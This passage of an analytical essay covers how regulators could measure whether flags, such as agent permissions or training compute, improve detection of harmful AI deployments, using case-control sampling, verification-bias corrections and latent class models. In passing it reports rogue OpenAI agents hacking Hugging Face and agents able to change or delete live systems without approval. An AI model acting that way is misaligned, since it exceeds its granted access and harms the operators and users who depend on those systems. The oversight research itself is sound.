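Measuring how much any of these features adds to detection requires data on both harmful and harmless deployments. Incident databases collect reports of harm and leave out comparable deployments that caused none. Suppose a database contains 40 harmful deployments, and in 24 of them the agent could change live systems without approval. A flag for that permission has a true positive rate of 60% on these cases. The flag is useless if 60% of harmless deployments also have the permission and very useful if only 2% do, but the database has no data on harmless deployments to show which is the case.

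Even the number of harms may be unknown. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that after incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic made headlines around the world, the Commission had to ask both companies how many safety incidents had occurred.

Recorded harms may also be unrepresentative. Suppose 2% of deployments cause harm, whatever their size, but the press reports half of the harms from large deployments and only 5% of those from small ones. Among 1,000 large and 9,000 small deployments, 20 large and 180 small ones cause harm, and the press reports 10 of the large cases and 9 of the small ones. A flag for large deployments would appear to catch 53% of harmful cases at an FPR of 10%, with an odds ratio of 10. Size has no association with harm in this example, so the odds ratio reflects only the tenfold difference in reporting.

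The AI Act could produce a similar distortion. Providers must report serious incidents involving models with systemic-risk status, but a model below the compute threshold has that status only if the Commission designates it. Regulators may therefore hear about more incidents from models above the threshold, even if models below it cause harm equally often.

### Sampling harmless deployments

A case-control study can supply the missing comparison. Researchers take the known harmful deployments and add a random sample of harmless ones from the same population and period. Suppose they sample 400 harmless deployments, and 80 have the permission.

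| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can change live systems without approval | 24 | 80 |
| Agent cannot | 16 | 320 |
| Total | 40 | 400 |

The TPR is 60%, the FPR is 20%, and the odds ratio is (24 × 320) / (16 × 80), or 6. If the researchers also record the existing monitor's score for each deployment, they can plot ROC curves with and without the new flag and measure how much the flag improves detection.

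They can also fit a logistic regression. If they include a share f₁ of all harmful deployments and a share f₀ of all harmless ones, then for deployments with any given features

odds of harm in the sample = (f₁ / f₀) × odds of harm in the population

Taking logarithms adds ln(f₁ / f₀) to the constant α and leaves every other coefficient unchanged. The odds ratios are therefore valid, but the predicted risks are too high unless the researchers correct the constant.

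The researchers chose the mix of cases, so calculating precision and net benefit still requires an outside estimate of the base rate. The next table applies the same TPR and FPR to three possible base rates, counting one catch as worth 50 false alarms.

| Base rate | Precision | Net benefit per 10,000 deployments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | −34 catches |
| 1% | 2.9% | +20 catches |
| 5% | 13.6% | +262 catches |

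The flag is worth using if more than about 0.7% of deployments are harmful. A rough outside estimate of this base rate is therefore enough, as long as it shows whether the rate is above or below 0.7%.

Researchers often match the cases in such studies, for example by choosing harmless deployments with the same areas of use as the harmful ones. This would be a mistake if area of use is part of the baseline. Matching gives both groups the same mix of areas, so area of use appears to have no predictive value, and a new flag may then look more useful than it is.

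### When auditors check only flagged deployments

Verification bias occurs when a flag influences which cases people investigate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 deployments are harmful. A flag fires on 30 of these and on 190 of the 950 harmless ones, so its TPR is 60% and its FPR 20%. Auditors investigate every flagged deployment and a random tenth of the others.

| | Flagged, all investigated | Not flagged | Not flagged but investigated |
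|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 30 | 20 | 2 |
| Harmless | 190 | 760 | 76 |

Among the investigated deployments, the flag has a TPR of 30/32, or 94%, and an FPR of 190/266, or 71%. If the auditors had investigated only flagged deployments, the TPR would have appeared to be 100%, because they would never have found a harmful deployment that the flag missed.

The auditors can correct this by counting each unflagged deployment they investigated ten times. The two harmful ones then count as 20, and the TPR is 30/50, or 60%. The correction works only if they chose the unflagged deployments at random or with known probabilities. If they investigated only those that attracted complaints, they couldn't know how many others each one represented. The estimate is also imprecise. If they had happened to find one harmful unflagged deployment instead of two, the corrected TPR would have been 75%, and with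 four, 43%.

The benefit of adding a flag can be easier to measure than its true positive rate (TPR). Suppose a new flag marks 60 deployments that the existing flag passed, and auditors investigate all 60 and find that 6 are harmful. The new flag adds 6 catches and 54 false alarms, so it is worth adding if one catch outweighs 9 false alarms. Auditors can work this out without knowing how many harmful deployments both flags missed, which they would need to know to calculate the TPR. They should also investigate the next 60 deployments that the existing flag would mark if its cut-off were loosened, since loosening it may catch more harmful deployments for the same effort.

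Safeguards cause the opposite error, because a flag looks worse when the controls it triggers work. If extra controls on flagged deployments prevent half of the harm, only 15 of the 30 that would have been harmful cause any. The other 20, which have no extra controls, all still cause harm. The flag then appears to have caught 15 of 35 harmful deployments, or 43%.

### Estimating detection without a reliable label

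Even a thorough investigation may leave auditors unsure whether a deployment was harmful. Doctors have the same problem with latent tuberculosis, an infection without active disease, because no perfect test for it exists. Treating an older test as the truth when evaluating a new one does not solve the problem, because it amounts to assuming that the new test adds nothing, as Ling, Pai and colleagues (2014) point out in *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*.

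They instead use a latent class model, which treats the true status as unknown and both tests as fallible. For two flags whose errors are independent, the share of deployments on which both fire is

b × TPR₁ × TPR₂ + (1 − b) × FPR₁ × FPR₂

where b is the base rate. Similar formulas give the shares on which only the first fires, only the second fires, and neither fires. These four shares add up to 1, so the data provide three independent numbers. There are five unknowns: the base rate, and the TPR and FPR of each flag.

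Ling and colleagues supply the missing information with prior distributions, which express what earlier studies suggest about at least two of the unknowns. A Bayesian calculation combines these with the data and gives a range of plausible values for the AUC gain and the IDI. If the tests tend to make the same mistakes, the model has two more unknowns and needs informative priors for at least four in total.

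The method was tested on simulated samples of 1,000 people, 30% of whom were infected. The old test detected 70% of infected people and wrongly flagged 10% of uninfected people, while the new one detected 80% and wrongly flagged 5%.

| Errors of the two tests | Model assumes | True AUC gain | Estimated AUC gain | True IDI | Estimated IDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independence | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
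| Related | A relationship | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Related | Independence | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.41 |

The last row describes the likely danger with deployments. Two flags that both depend on tool access will tend to make the same mistakes, so a model that assumes they are independent overstates the evidence of harm when they agree.

The results also depend on the priors. In simulations with independent errors, Ling and colleagues fixed the old test's TPR at 80% and its FPR at 7.5%, not far from the true values. The IDI estimate was too low by 0.17 on average, and the 95% intervals never contained the true value. A broad prior centred on the same wrong values gave almost as large an error, but its intervals were wide enough to contain the true value 99% of the time.

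On real data, the method suggested that a blood test for latent tuberculosis added much more to the traditional skin test in Portugal (an AUC gain of 0.21) than in India (0.08). Many of the Portuguese health workers had received a tuberculosis vaccine after infancy, which causes false positives on the skin test, so the blood test had a weaker baseline to improve on.

The method is harder to apply to deployments because serious harm is much rarer than latent tuberculosis was in these studies. Suppose a flag fires on 10.6% of deployments and has a known TPR of 70%. The base rate of serious harm is then 1% if the flag's FPR is 10%, but 2.6% if the FPR is 9%. A regulator would therefore need to know the FPR very accurately, whereas Ling and colleagues could at least take their priors for tuberculosis from a meta-analysis. A regulator could use the method to see which increments are compatible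 with its assumptions, but would still need investigations.

### When too few incidents exist to test a flag

A regulator that requires statistical significance can discard a good flag because harm is rare. If it knows of only eight harmful deployments, it has a 64% chance of rejecting a flag that catches 50% of all harmful deployments and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones.

Knowing how a harm happens can sometimes replace missing data. An agent has to be able to change a live database to delete it, so a flag for that ability has a true positive rate of 100% for this harm, even if no agent has yet deleted one. The regulator can estimate the false positive rate by counting how many deployments have the ability, which may be most of them. A list of permissions may also understate what an agent can do. Uuk mentions the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by rogue OpenAI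 agents.

The argument from mechanism is weaker for training compute. More compute tends to make models more capable, but not every serious harm requires it. *Small models, big threats* notes that someone using AI to design a deadly pathogen might need very little compute, though it adds that limits on compute can still prevent some attackers from operating on a large scale.

The case for precaution is strongest when waiting for data would mean waiting for a catastrophe. If extra scrutiny of a deployment costs $50,000 and would prevent a catastrophe costing $1 billion, the scrutiny is worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe is above about 1 in 20,000. A regulator would need about 60,000 comparable deployments without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the risk is lower than that. A few hundred uneventful deployments are therefore poor evidence that the scrutiny is unnecessary.

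However, similar reasoning could justify a flag for almost any frightening possibility, and every flag takes up time that reviewers could spend on other deployments. Plausible mechanisms can also be wrong, as the failure of drugs that targeted HDL cholesterol showed. Heim and Koessler would allow precautionary safeguards based on compute, provided that regulators can remove them if they prove unnecessary.

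The AI Act gives the Commission some room for precaution. Harm already caused is one of eleven criteria it considers when deciding whether to add a use to Annex III. Others include the system's autonomy, the extent of its use and how easily people can reverse the outcome. To remove a use, the Commission must find that the system no longer poses a significant risk and that removal wouldn't reduce the overall level of protection. A regulator can hardly show that the risk is no longer significant without data on the listed systems, so it should start collecting that data when it adopts the flag.

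### Records that would make a test possible

To measure how much a flag adds to detection, researchers would need a register that includes harmless deployments. For each deployment, the register should record the model and its training compute, the intended use, the agent's tools and permissions, the actions that need approval, and the number of users. It should also date any changes, because an agent may gain new permissions after launch. Researchers would also need a fixed definition of harm, the same follow-up period for every deployment, and a record of any safeguards the flag triggered. Auditors should investigate a random sample of unflagged deployments, ideally without knowing whether the flag had marked them.

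EU law already requires some of these records. Providers must register Annex III systems that they consider exempt, so regulators could investigate a random sample and estimate how often exempt systems are harmful. From 2 December 2027, certain organisations that use Annex III systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights before deployment and report the results to a national authority. Uuk reports that the Commission is seeking comments on a template, which could make the assessments easier to compare. But these records cover only uses listed in Annex III, so regulators can't use them to estimate how much harm occurs elsewhere. Uuk also describes an open letter urging the EU to check providers' claims about compute and evaluation results, since the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves.

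Estimating a true positive rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 harmful deployments. If 1% of deployments cause serious harm in a year, researchers would have to follow about 9,600 deployments for a year to find 96 harmful ones. A case-control design would let them collect detailed records for only those 96 and a few hundred harmless ones, but someone would still have to find the 96. Few companies have 9,600 deployments, so they would probably have to pool their records.
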